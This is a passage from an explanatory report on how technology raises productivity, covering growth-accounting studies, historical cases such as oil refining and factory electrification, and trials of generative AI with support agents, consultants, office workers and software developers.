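The journal version, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), keeps the main conclusions that most growth came from incumbents and from better versions of existing products, and that firms contributed more to growth by improving their own products than by displacing rivals.

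### Why young firms can still account for half of growth

Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, studied almost the same firms and years and found that firms up to five years old account for almost half of growth, three times their share of employment. Large established firms employ a quarter of workers but contribute a tenth of growth.

Klenow and Li also find that most growth comes from firms improving their own products. This is compatible with their figure for young firms, which classifies growth by who produced it rather than how. A three-year-old company that improves the one program it sells can count towards both figures.

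Estimates differ on how much young firms contribute to growth. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues repeated their estimate using year-by-year changes in employment, firms up to five years old contributed about 23% of growth, half of Klenow and Li's figure. Part of the gap may come from treating a firm's size as a guide to the quality of its products. Young firms can take years to find customers and raise money, so they may be smaller than the quality of their products would suggest. Garcia-Macia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which would make their estimate for young firms too low.

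The evidence that established firms collect most of the value is therefore weaker than the evidence that most growth comes from improving existing products.

### What employment data leave out

Employment is a poor guide to innovation when a firm can raise output without hiring, or can't expand as fast as its productivity would justify. Garcia-Macia and colleagues tested this with manufacturing data, which also covered output and productivity. They asked how many jobs each firm would have gained or lost if employment had followed those measures.

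| How the researchers measured change, 2003–13 | Own-product improvement | Creative destruction | New varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment over five years (main estimate) | 73% | 23% | 5% |
| Leaving out mergers and acquisitions | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Employment over one year | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Output | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| Productivity | 41% | 49% | 10% |

The last row is the most serious challenge to the main result. Firms' productivity changes by much more than their employment does, and large changes count as creative destruction in the model. But estimates of a single firm's productivity contain a lot of error, which also shows up as large gains and losses, so 41% is probably too low. New varieties account for 10% or less in every row.

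That small share for new varieties is an indirect estimate. Average firm size barely changed over the period, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred growth in the number of products from growth in total employment. The share fell from 13% to 5% mainly because employment growth fell from 2.4% to 0.5% a year. A new invention that takes customers from an older one, as digital cameras did from film, would mostly appear as creative destruction, or as own-product improvement if the same company sold both. The share therefore doesn't measure how much inventions contribute.

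The method also treats the three sources as separate, although one may depend on another. When an insurer uses computers to improve its service, the gain counts as the insurer's own, even though it required another company's new product. In computing and communications, where many of those products originated, total factor productivity growth rose from 11.8% a year in 1983–93 to 26.4% in 1993–2003. The share from creative destruction increased from 17% to 36%, then fell to 15% when growth slowed. These shares imply that creative destruction accounted for about half of the acceleration, and own-product improvement for nearly all the rest. The numbers are rough because the model assumes steady growth within each decade, which fits a boom poorly.

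The main limitation for the comparison with AI is that this model treats better products and better processes alike. A firm that makes its kettles 10% better gains sales in the same way as a firm that makes the same kettles with 10% less labour. The 73% therefore includes growth from cheaper production as well as from better goods, whether a factory bought a faster drill or rebuilt its whole assembly line. These estimates suggest that improving existing products contributed more to growth than creating new ones, but they are not evidence that adding technology to existing processes contributes more than redesigning them.

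### Small changes inside one factory

Studies of individual plants come closer to that comparison, because researchers could see what the engineers changed. DuPont, the chemical company, gave the economist Samuel Hollander access to thirty years of cost records from its rayon plants. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) found that technical change, rather than higher output, accounted for a very high proportion of the productivity gains. He also found that minor technical changes brought most of the cost savings. A minor change could still alter who did what on the factory floor, so some of these savings may count as gains from redesign.

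Oil refining offers a more detailed record. Refiners "crack" heavy oil, splitting its large molecules to make gasoline, and they have replaced their cracking processes several times since 1913. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, separated the introduction of each process, up to the first commercial plant, from later improvements. He estimated the labour, fuel, raw material and capital that refiners needed to make enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

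The Burton process, the first commercially successful cracking process, took 56 hours of labour in 1913 and 9.1 hours in 1922. Its successor, Tube and Tank, took 12.3 hours when it was new, more than the mature Burton process, but it used less fuel and capital. The table gives the change in each input at every stage for which Enos had figures.

| Stage | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
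| Improving Burton, 1913–22 | −84% | −46% | −38% | −23% |
| Replacing it with Tube and Tank, 1922 | +35% | −19% | +6% | −31% |
| Improving Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | −64% | −29% | −42% | −46% |
| Replacing it with the Houdry process, 1938 | +7% | −68% | +25% | +43% |
| Replacing Houdry, as it was in 1938, with fluid catalytic cracking, 1942 | −83% | +128% | −26% | −38% |
| Improving fluid catalytic cracking, 1942–55 | −50% | −67% | −27% | +50% |

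(Capital is in the dollars of the day. Refinery construction prices more than doubled between 1942 and 1955, so the final 50% rise probably hides a fall.)

Enos concluded that improving a process mattered as much as introducing it, and that inputs seemed to fall more when refiners improved a process than when they replaced it. His figures support this for labour. Labour per unit of output fell 140-fold between 1913 and 1955. The three periods of improvement together cut it 34-fold, and the three replacements together cut it fourfold. Improvement also accounted for almost all of the saving in raw material, but only about half of the saving in capital.

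*Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reaches a similar judgement about fluid catalytic cracking, in which oil reacts in a moving bed of powdered catalyst. In 1942 the process was no more profitable to run than existing ones. Fifty years of improvements gave it its great potential, though none was as ingenious as the original idea.

These numbers need some care because Enos counts larger plants as improvements, along with advances borrowed from other industries and operators' growing skill. Building a plant several times bigger is not a small change. He also chose only successful processes, so the record leaves out new ones that failed and cost their backers money. The new processes also brought benefits beyond lower inputs. The Burton process could not run continuously because workers had to shut it down every day or so for cleaning. The catalytic processes mainly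 produced better gasoline, just as car makers were designing engines to use it.

Improvement and replacement also depended on each other. The processes that replaced Burton's used labour less efficiently at first, and became more efficient only because refiners kept working on them for years. If refiners had judged Tube and Tank by its labour costs in 1922, they might have kept the old process and missed the later gains. Companies face a similar problem when they compare a redesigned process in its first months with an old one that staff have spent a decade improving.

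Refining also provides evidence about who profits from new processes. Enos found that people close to the oil industry but outside the major firms made almost all the inventions. The chemist Carleton Ellis received about $225,000 for his Tube and Tank patents. Enos roughly estimated that Standard Oil of New Jersey, which bought them, made hundreds of millions of dollars. A large firm could use the process in far more plants than an inventor could.

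Paper mills show a comparable pattern. *Informal Thinkering*, a comparison of pulp and paper mills in Canada and India, found that occasional large technical changes explained little of the difference in performance between mills, and that managing change continuously mattered more. This is weaker evidence for small improvements than it looks, because if every mill had bought the same new machines, those machines could have greatly raised productivity everywhere without explaining any difference between mills.

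### The factory that kept its shafts

The strongest counterexample is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried power to each machine. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Builders made factories several storeys high, with heavy frames, to keep the machines close to the shafts.

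Many factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one motor, or with a motor for each group of machines, while keeping the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and reduced friction, but power was a small part of most factories' costs. If power were, hypothetically, 3% of costs and a motor saved a third of that, total costs would fall by 1%.

The large gains came when engineers put a small motor on each machine. Without overhead shafts, factories could be lightly built and on one floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of by power needs. Cranes could move materials overhead, and one department could stop without stopping the rest.

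This change took about forty years. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of factory power around 1900 and about half around 1920. Much of the delay came from old factories that still worked. Replacing them was rarely profitable, so the new layouts spread first in industries that were already building new plants. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David estimated that growth in electric motor capacity could account for roughly half of that acceleration.

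That estimate is a correlation across industries, and other things changed over the same period. Electricity became cheaper, and immigration restrictions made labour more expensive, which gave factories another reason to use less of it. The move from swapping engines to rebuilding factories was also gradual, and engineers learned how to use electric power from group motors along the way. Still, a factory that kept its shafts probably could not have made most of the later savings, because those savings came from removing the shafts.

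Electrification also shows why the estimates from job data need caution. The rebuilt factories often made the same goods as before, for the same owners, so the method of Garcia-Macia and colleagues, if applied to the 1920s, would attribute much of the gain from redesign to incumbents improving their own products.

### Computers and the organisation of work

David wrote about dynamos because economists in 1990 could see computers in many offices but little sign of them in productivity statistics. He argued that the gains might come only after a similar reorganisation.

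*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, combined data on computers and output at about 300 large American firms with a survey of how those firms organised work. Firms with more computers tended to employ more skilled people and to give teams and individual workers more authority over decisions. Computers also contributed more to output in firms that organised work this way. In a 1998 summary of this research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms with both computers and decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without decentralising work could end up worse off than firms with neither.

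A survey like this cannot rule out that good managers both buy computers and organise work well, which would make the combination look more productive than it is. The timing of the gains offers some separate evidence. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003) covers 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers added about as much to output as an ordinary investment would over one year, but up to five times as much over five to seven years. Slow reorganisation would produce this pattern, as the J-curve predicts, but so would workers gradually learning to use the machines within unchanged jobs.

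### Which way of using a technology each case supports

None of these cases fits one way of using a technology perfectly. Refiners, for example, replaced whole plants and then spent years improving them, but the product was still gasoline.

| Case | What it supports |
|---|---|
| DuPont's rayon plants | Mostly add-on use, through many minor changes to a process that kept making the same product |
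| Oil refining | Process redesign followed by long improvement, with improvement bringing most of the saving in labour |
| Factory electrification | Process redesign |
| Computers in large firms, 1987–94 | Add-on use for ordinary returns, and process redesign for larger ones |
| The computing and communications industry, 1993–2003 | New applications, which probably explain much of its creative destruction, alongside improvements to existing products |
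| US growth, 1983–2013 | Add-on use and process redesign together, ahead of new applications, with no way to divide the credit between the two |

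## Experiments with individual workers in writing, consulting, customer service and office work

Generative AI is too new to have a record like those of the refineries and factories, but researchers can test it directly on workers, often in randomised trials, which nobody did with electric motors. In nearly all of these trials, AI was added to existing processes.

### Short trials on set tasks

In the early experiments, researchers chose the tasks. In a trial published in 2023 by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 college-educated professionals did short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails. The half who could use ChatGPT took 40% less time than the others, and graders marked their work 18% higher.

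A 40% time saving makes writing 1.67 times faster. If an office worker spends a fifth of the week writing and nothing else changes, the bottleneck formula gives a productivity gain of about 9% for the whole week, provided the worker has something useful to do with the time saved.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. The researchers also set a business case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, because solving it required using details from interview notes to interpret spreadsheet figures. On that case, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

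A firm that added the model to all its casework would get both effects. Its net gain would depend on how much a wrong answer cost and how many cases were beyond the model's abilities. The consultants couldn't easily identify those cases.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues later tested how well almost 800 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, came up with product ideas. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. This trial comes closest to testing a redesign, because it varied who did the work as well as which tool they had. It suggests that a company could give one person work that used to take two. But judges rated proposals from a short exercise, so the trial couldn't measure how the products would have sold or what a second person would have noticed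 months later.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found less favourable results. It pooled more than 100 experiments in which people worked with AI, mostly older kinds than today's language models. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. People working with AI tended to do badly at making decisions and better at creating content.

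The meta-analysis suggests that a clerk with AI usually outperforms a clerk without it, which is the relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to give its clerks an AI tool. A company considering removing the clerk from a step needs to compare AI alone with the clerk using AI. Where AI alone does better, keeping the clerk in that step lowers performance, and the case for redesigning the process is stronger.

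### A software company's support staff

Trials on set tasks leave out the unfamiliar problems, interruptions and habits of a real job. The first large study of generative AI in a workplace, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), began before ChatGPT existed. It followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time diagnosing the problem.

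The company's new tool was an add-on to its existing customer service chats. It suggested replies during chats and offered links to technical documents. It used a model from OpenAI's GPT family, which the supplier had trained further on the company's own chats, labelled to show which agents performed best. Only agents saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. On average, they followed 38% of them.

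Agents on the same team got the tool in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the company had bought a limited number of licences and two of the supplier's employees trained the agents in small groups. The company did not assign the tool at random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how each agent's output changed after getting the tool, and subtracted the change over the same months among agents who did not have it yet.

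Customer service agents with the AI tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, but part of this gap of almost 50% arose because the company had given the tool to agents who were already faster. Comparing agents in the same months and places reduces the estimated gain to 24%. Comparing each agent with their own earlier record, and allowing for growing experience, reduces it to 15%. A company that relied on the raw comparison would have overestimated the tool's effect about threefold.

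The 15% estimate is somewhat uncertain because managers chose who trained first. The company had run a small randomised pilot that gave the tool to about 25 of some 50 agents. The researchers found a similar gain among the 22 they could trace, but they had to compare them with other colleagues because they could not identify the pilot's control group. They also made an estimate using the date each team started, since managers were less likely to have based that date on one person's performance. That gain was almost twice as large, so the 15% is at the cautious end of their estimates.

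Agents handled about 15% more chats an hour. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, which alone would let an agent handle about 9% more, and the rest of the gain came from running more chats at once. The share of issues that agents resolved stayed at about 82%, and customers' ratings did not change.

This workplace suited add-on use unusually well. Agents worked individually, and the quality of one agent's work did not directly affect another's. Replies went to customers without approval, so there was no queue like the one for the kettle shop's supervisor. An agent who finished early could take the next customer. The same tool would probably achieve less in a process with more handovers.

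The 15% figure leaves out some benefits. Customers were less likely to ask for a manager, which saves managers' time, and new agents were less likely to leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that turnover in such centres is 60% a year and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000. A company that loses fewer new staff could save a good deal even if each agent worked no faster.

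### Alibaba's trial of suggested replies

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a stronger design, in a different kind of support work. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents on its shopping platform Taobao and withheld it from 3,045 others. The agents, all in the job for less than a year, dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. They handled 2.56 million chats during the trial and the four weeks before it.

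The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which agents could send with one click, edit or ignore. About 18% of the agents who had the assistant never used it, and 6% used it in every chat.

Because use varied so much, the trial has two estimates of the assistant's effect. The intent-to-treat estimate is the average effect on everyone who was offered the tool, including people who never used it. This comparison is fair because the offer was made at random. A company that buys licences for all its staff will get roughly this result. The second estimate is the effect of going from no use to use in every chat. Access raised the proportion of chats in which agents used the assistant by about 25 percentage points, so the second estimate is the intent-to-treat estimate divided by 0.25. This calculation assumes that having the assistant on screen has no effect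 on agents who ignore it. Ni and colleagues checked this among agents who never used the assistant and found no significant effect.

| Outcome in the Alibaba trial | Effect of offering the assistant | Effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
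| Customers who came back with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

The bottleneck formula explains the gap between the first two rows. Agents took about 36 seconds on average to identify the problem, in a chat that lasted almost eight minutes. Making that part 7.9% faster shortens the chat by only about 0.6%, and making it instantaneous would shorten the chat by less than 8%. The actual saving was slightly larger than 0.6% because the assistant also proposed solutions and agents replied faster in the closing part of the chat. Much of the rest of a chat depends on things the assistant couldn't speed up, such as contacting the seller or getting approval for a refund.

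Repeat contacts are the trial's closest measure of finished work. Before and during the trial, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not change that rate. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules about what an agent may offer stayed the same. Agents could answer faster and more politely but could not approve a refund that the rules prohibited.

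Faster chats and better ratings still have value, though customers rated only about 15% of chats. Customers also wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer photographs, which may mean they had less to explain. No measure of the company's productivity would include that saving in customers' effort.

In a separate randomised trial, Zhang and Narayandas (2026) also found that AI-suggested replies sped up responses and improved customers' mood. The size of the effect varied with what the customer wanted and whether they had already dealt with a chatbot.

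### Why novices gain more than experts

The clearest pattern in these trials is that less skilled and less experienced workers gain much more from AI than the best ones, whose performance sometimes falls. Averages across a workforce don't show this difference.

| Trial | Weaker workers | Stronger workers |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants with GPT-4 | Quality 43% higher, among those below average | Quality 17% higher, among those above average |
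| Software support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 36% more issues resolved an hour, in the lowest fifth | No gain in issues resolved, with slightly lower quality, in the top fifth |
| Alibaba, Ni and colleagues | Customer rating 0.81 points higher, in the lowest fifth | Customer rating 0.28 points lower, in the top fifth |

At the software company, the most likely explanation is that the tool learned the best agents' habits from their chats and passed them on. New agents got questions an expert would ask, such as whether the customer's caps lock was on, while experts got a version of their own advice. After the tool arrived, weaker agents' wording also moved closer to that of the strongest agents, although a change in customers' questions could account for some of this.

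New agents improved faster with the AI tool. Agents without it resolved about 1.8 issues an hour at first and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Agents who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and more than 3 after five months. Part of the improvement came from learning. When the software broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Breakdowns were rare and not random, so the evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence on speed.

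The tool shortened chats about moderately rare topics by 14%, compared with 11% for the rarest topics and around 10% for payroll and account access, which made up half of all chats. It had seen the most examples of these common questions, but even a novice knows how to handle one such as a password reset. A company deciding where to add AI should therefore look for steps where its own staff are weak, which may not be the steps where the AI performs best.

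Alibaba's top agents could have ignored the assistant, so its effect on them is puzzling. They did use it less, in 18% of chats against 39% for the lowest-rated group. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted the agents' routine. Taobao's agents run two or three chats at once, and with the assistant the top group spent more time away from each chat attending to others, replied more slowly in the later stages and had more customers return within ten minutes. The increase in time away is only weakly significant, so this explanation is plausible but not settled.

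The table may also overstate the gap in gains between novices and experts at Alibaba, because the researchers sorted agents by their ratings in the month before the trial. Some agents in the lowest group had just had a bad month and would have recovered anyway, and some in the top group had been lucky. A comparison with similar agents who lacked the tool should remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the lowest group, 0.81 points, is almost the same as the month-to-month rise among agents in that group who had the tool, 0.80 points. If both figures are right, low-rated agents without the tool hardly recovered at all, which would be surprising. The rise in repeat contacts among top agents is less open to this objection, because the researchers did not sort agents by repeat contacts.

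Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their own data for the same problem and found no strong sign of it. Output rose among weak, average and strong agents after they got the tool, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered the strong agents' output.

Because AI helps novices more than experts, the value of adding it to an existing process depends on who does the work. A call centre that replaces more than half its staff each year always has novices, so the gain recurs with every intake. A law firm or an engineering office with experienced staff and low turnover may gain much less from a similar tool. The experts' small losses could also become a problem. Top agents at the software company followed more of the suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats, which the tool depended on for training. If the best agents stop working out their own answers,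 later versions will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such decline during their study.

A company whose novices now perform like experienced staff could make a small change and hire more novices, or it could redesign the process by using the same recorded expertise to build a system that answers customers without the novices. The trials did not cover this choice.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 firms

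Unlike support agents, who spend nearly all their time on one kind of task, office workers divide theirs among emails, meetings and documents, and most of that work involves colleagues. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. About half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Outlook, Teams and Word. Copilot can summarise a long email thread, draft a reply or write up a meeting.

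The researchers had records of what people did in these programs but not of what they wrote. They could see how long each person spent on email each week and how many documents they finished, but not the quality of the emails or documents. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The random assignment limits how much that could have affected the results, and several of the main findings are unfavorable to Copilot.

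Before the trial, the workers spent nearly 12 hours a week on email. Copilot reduced this, but published estimates of the reduction range from 1.3 to 3.6 hours, mostly because they describe different groups of workers.

| Estimate | Fewer hours of email a week | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First version, everyone offered Copilot | 1.3 | 11% |
| First version, workers who used it in more than half the weeks | 3.6 | 31% |
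| Revised version, everyone offered Copilot | 1.4 | 12% |
| Revised version, the 80% who used it | 2 | 17% |

The revised version of the study covers the second half of the trial, after people had time to get used to the tool. The study's abstract gives a reduction of two hours a week for Copilot users, and Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* gives the study's intent-to-treat figure of 1.4 hours.

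The two versions give similar estimates of the time saved by offering workers Copilot, 1.3 hours in the first and 1.4 in the revised version, but they divide the saving differently. The first version counted as users only those who had used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, and its figures imply that access made about 36% of the workers regular users. Dividing 1.3 hours by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours. This assigns the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. The revised version divides a similar total among a much larger group, so its figure of two hours is safer for a typical user. For a company deciding whether to buy a licence for everyone, 1.4 hours is the relevant figure.

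Even those estimates understate how much time AI in general can save on email, because the trial compared Copilot users with workers who could still use ChatGPT or another tool.

Workers spent less time on email but replied to about as many threads as before, roughly 14 a week, and about as quickly. They did not save time in meetings. In the first version of the paper, people spent a little over five hours a week in Teams meetings, and those with Copilot spent about five minutes more, a difference that chance could easily explain. The number of documents they finished did not change either. In the revised version, Dillon and colleagues still found no change in the quantity or mix of tasks people did.

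Copilot use also varied widely between firms, although everyone in the trial with a licence had the same software. Dillon and colleagues found that a worker's firm explained more of the variation in use than the worker's own habits before the trial. The study did not assign workers to firms at random, so the difference could come from managers' encouragement, training, rules about confidential data or the kind of work each firm does. The finding still counts against the idea that add-on use needs no organisational effort.

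### What people could change alone

Dillon and colleagues considered two explanations for why email time fell but meeting time did not change. The first is that if AI makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them or use them for work they used to do separately, and the extra time may cancel out the saving. The second is that one person can decide how to deal with an inbox, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone who attends to agree.

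The details support the coordination explanation. If people had been using meetings differently, the kinds of meeting they attended would probably have changed, but the researchers found only small changes. Time in recurring meetings stayed the same. The one change they saw was that workers with Copilot, presumably because they could read the summary, were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without a colleague's agreement.

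Documents are a partial exception to the rule that AI helps only with solitary work. People with Copilot finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 42 hours sooner on average, out of some 12 days, but finished documents they wrote alone no faster. Copilot may have made it easier to keep up with other people's edits, which each author can do alone. The 42-hour estimate is imprecise because more than half of the workers rarely used Word.

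Alibaba's results show a similar limit. Agents changed how quickly they diagnosed problems and how they wrote to customers, but the platform's rules still limited what they could offer, and the proportion of customers who came back stayed the same. The largest gain in output was at the software company, where agents controlled nearly everything in a chat.

These trials are good evidence that giving AI to individual workers changes how they work, but much weaker evidence about the gains from coordinated change, which their design almost ruled out. To estimate an effect on individuals, researchers have to give the tool to some members of a team and not to others. If only two people in a team of eight have Copilot, the team has little reason to abolish its weekly meeting, because the other six would not get Copilot's summary.

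Dillon and colleagues tried to address this by comparing workers with more and fewer close colleagues who also had Copilot. They found no clear difference. But even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average, and many workers had just one close colleague with it. A proper test would randomly assign whole teams or firms to get the tool or go without it, and preferably help some of those that got it reorganize their work.

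### What happened to the saved time

The effect on productivity depends mainly on how people used the hours they saved, and the studies vary widely in how much evidence they provide about this.

The support centre measured issues resolved per hour of work, so an agent's saved minutes counted only if the agent used them to help another customer. Its 15% gain is therefore a gain in labour productivity for the task. The company did not necessarily resolve 15% more issues in total, because faster replies do not create more customers with payroll problems. It would instead have gained either shorter waiting times or a smaller wage bill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no data on wages or on how many agents the company hired.

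In the Copilot trial, it is harder to tell how workers used the time they saved. According to the first version of the paper, workers with Copilot gained about an hour and a half a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without any email. That may be the most useful kind of working time, but the researchers could not see what anyone produced in it. Dillon and colleagues report that out-of-hours work fell by 0.36 hours a week among users, so some of the saved time became free time. Workers benefit from that, and output per hour rises if the out-of-hours work is counted in hours worked. Official statistics may well have missed those hours, in which case they would also miss the gain.

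The gain in output depends on how workers use the time they save. A saving of 1.4 hours is 3.5% of a 40-hour week. If all of that time went into equally useful work, a worker would get roughly 3.6% more done. If a third of it did, the gain would be roughly 1.2%. If none did, the company would pay for the licence without getting more output, though its staff would have a slightly easier week.

Surveys also find small average savings that vary widely. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) studies what workers do with the time AI saves. It finds that working time fell by an average of 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, and by 1.4% across all workers, including non-users. About half of the users reported almost no saving, a minority reported savings above 20%, and a few said AI had made their work take longer. These are workers' own estimates, which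 are less reliable than Outlook's records. The users had also chosen to use AI and decided where to use it.

Producing the same output in a shorter week, as the clerks at the kettle shop did, is a productivity gain. But workers take this gain as leisure, so it won't appear in the accounts of a company that pays fixed salaries.

### Older models and today's agents

All the trials in this section used models that are now several generations old. The software company's tool dates from 2020 and 2021, the consultants used GPT-4 in 2023, and the Alibaba trial took place in early 2024. The Copilot trial gave workers the tool in its first year on sale. Since then, AI systems have moved from suggesting sentences to completing multi-step tasks.

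The measured time savings are a poor guide to the present because a newer model would probably draft better, and it may now easily handle the case that misled the consultants. There will still be tasks that workers expect a new model to get right and it gets wrong, so the consultants' result still holds in general, but the 2023 trial can't show which tasks those are.

One result from the software company suggests that better models do not automatically bring larger gains. Its supplier updated the model during the rollout, and agents who joined later, with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined earlier. The versions were only months apart, so this provides little evidence about the effect of moving to a new generation of models.

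The limits that came from the organisation should last longer than those of the models. A better model would not have let Alibaba's agents approve refunds outside the rules or shortened a meeting that seven other people expected to attend.

If companies allowed it, an AI agent could read the complaint, contact the seller, issue the refund and close the case, taking over the steps that limited the people in the Alibaba trial. This would be a redesign, because it would change who decides and who checks. None of these trials tested such a redesign, and the finding that novices gain most might not hold under it. Workers can learn from each suggested reply they accept or reject, but reviewing finished cases requires enough knowledge to notice mistakes, and experienced staff may be better at that.

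Alibaba could separate the two explanations by giving some agents a current model under the old refund rules, and others the same model with authority to settle more cases on the spot. If customers in the first group contacted customer service again as often as before, and those in the second group did so less often, that would indicate that the refund rules had been the limit.

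## Software development: more code compared with more finished software

Some software companies already let AI approve work as well as draft it, which is the kind of change the Alibaba trial left out. Software development also has unusually good records. Programmers save their changes in small batches called commits. When a piece of work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which proposes adding the changes to the project's shared code, or repository. A colleague usually reviews the pull request before the programmer merges it. The project's owners periodically publish a release, a numbered version for people to use. Each of these events leaves a dated record, so researchers can see how much of a gain in writing code carries through to the later stages.

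### Trials of tools that complete code

The first AI coding tools suggested code as a programmer typed and left the rest of the work alone, so trials of them measured the effect of adding AI to an existing process. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial in which 95 freelance programmers wrote the same simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early completion tool, took 56% less time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, with a wide margin of error.

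Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each ran a trial that gave randomly chosen developers an AI code-completion tool for their ordinary work. Because the separate results were noisy, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled them in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

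A pull request is only a midpoint in making software. Developers can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

### METR's slowdown and its later results

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial designed to avoid that problem. The researchers, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks already existed, AI could not change their number, so the researchers compared how long the tasks took, including corrections after review.

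Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut the time by 20%.

Part of the slowdown came from the setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. The result is therefore weak evidence about beginners or new projects. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and their measured performance is more widely relevant, because many estimates of AI's benefits rely on workers' own reports.

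METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the original developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear that the coin flip would forbid AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks it probably underestimated the time AI saved.

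A lower pay rate also discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. The refusals do not prove a large speed-up, since developers in the first trial liked their tools but misjudged how the tools affected their time. But METR's view that AI was saving more time by early 2026 is plausible, because tools had moved from suggesting edits to carrying out tasks.

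METR has since tried other measures. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much more value they created with AI as well as how much faster they worked (METR, 2026). The two can differ greatly. A researcher might use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would have taken her a week, but if the dashboard was never worth a week of her time, the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed.

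A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using one of two AI models from Anthropic, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows that better models still save time on at least one task, but the pilot did not measure how much time either model saves compared with no AI.

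### A company that ordered twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an entire customer-support software company over more than two years, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company did not limit its developers' use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

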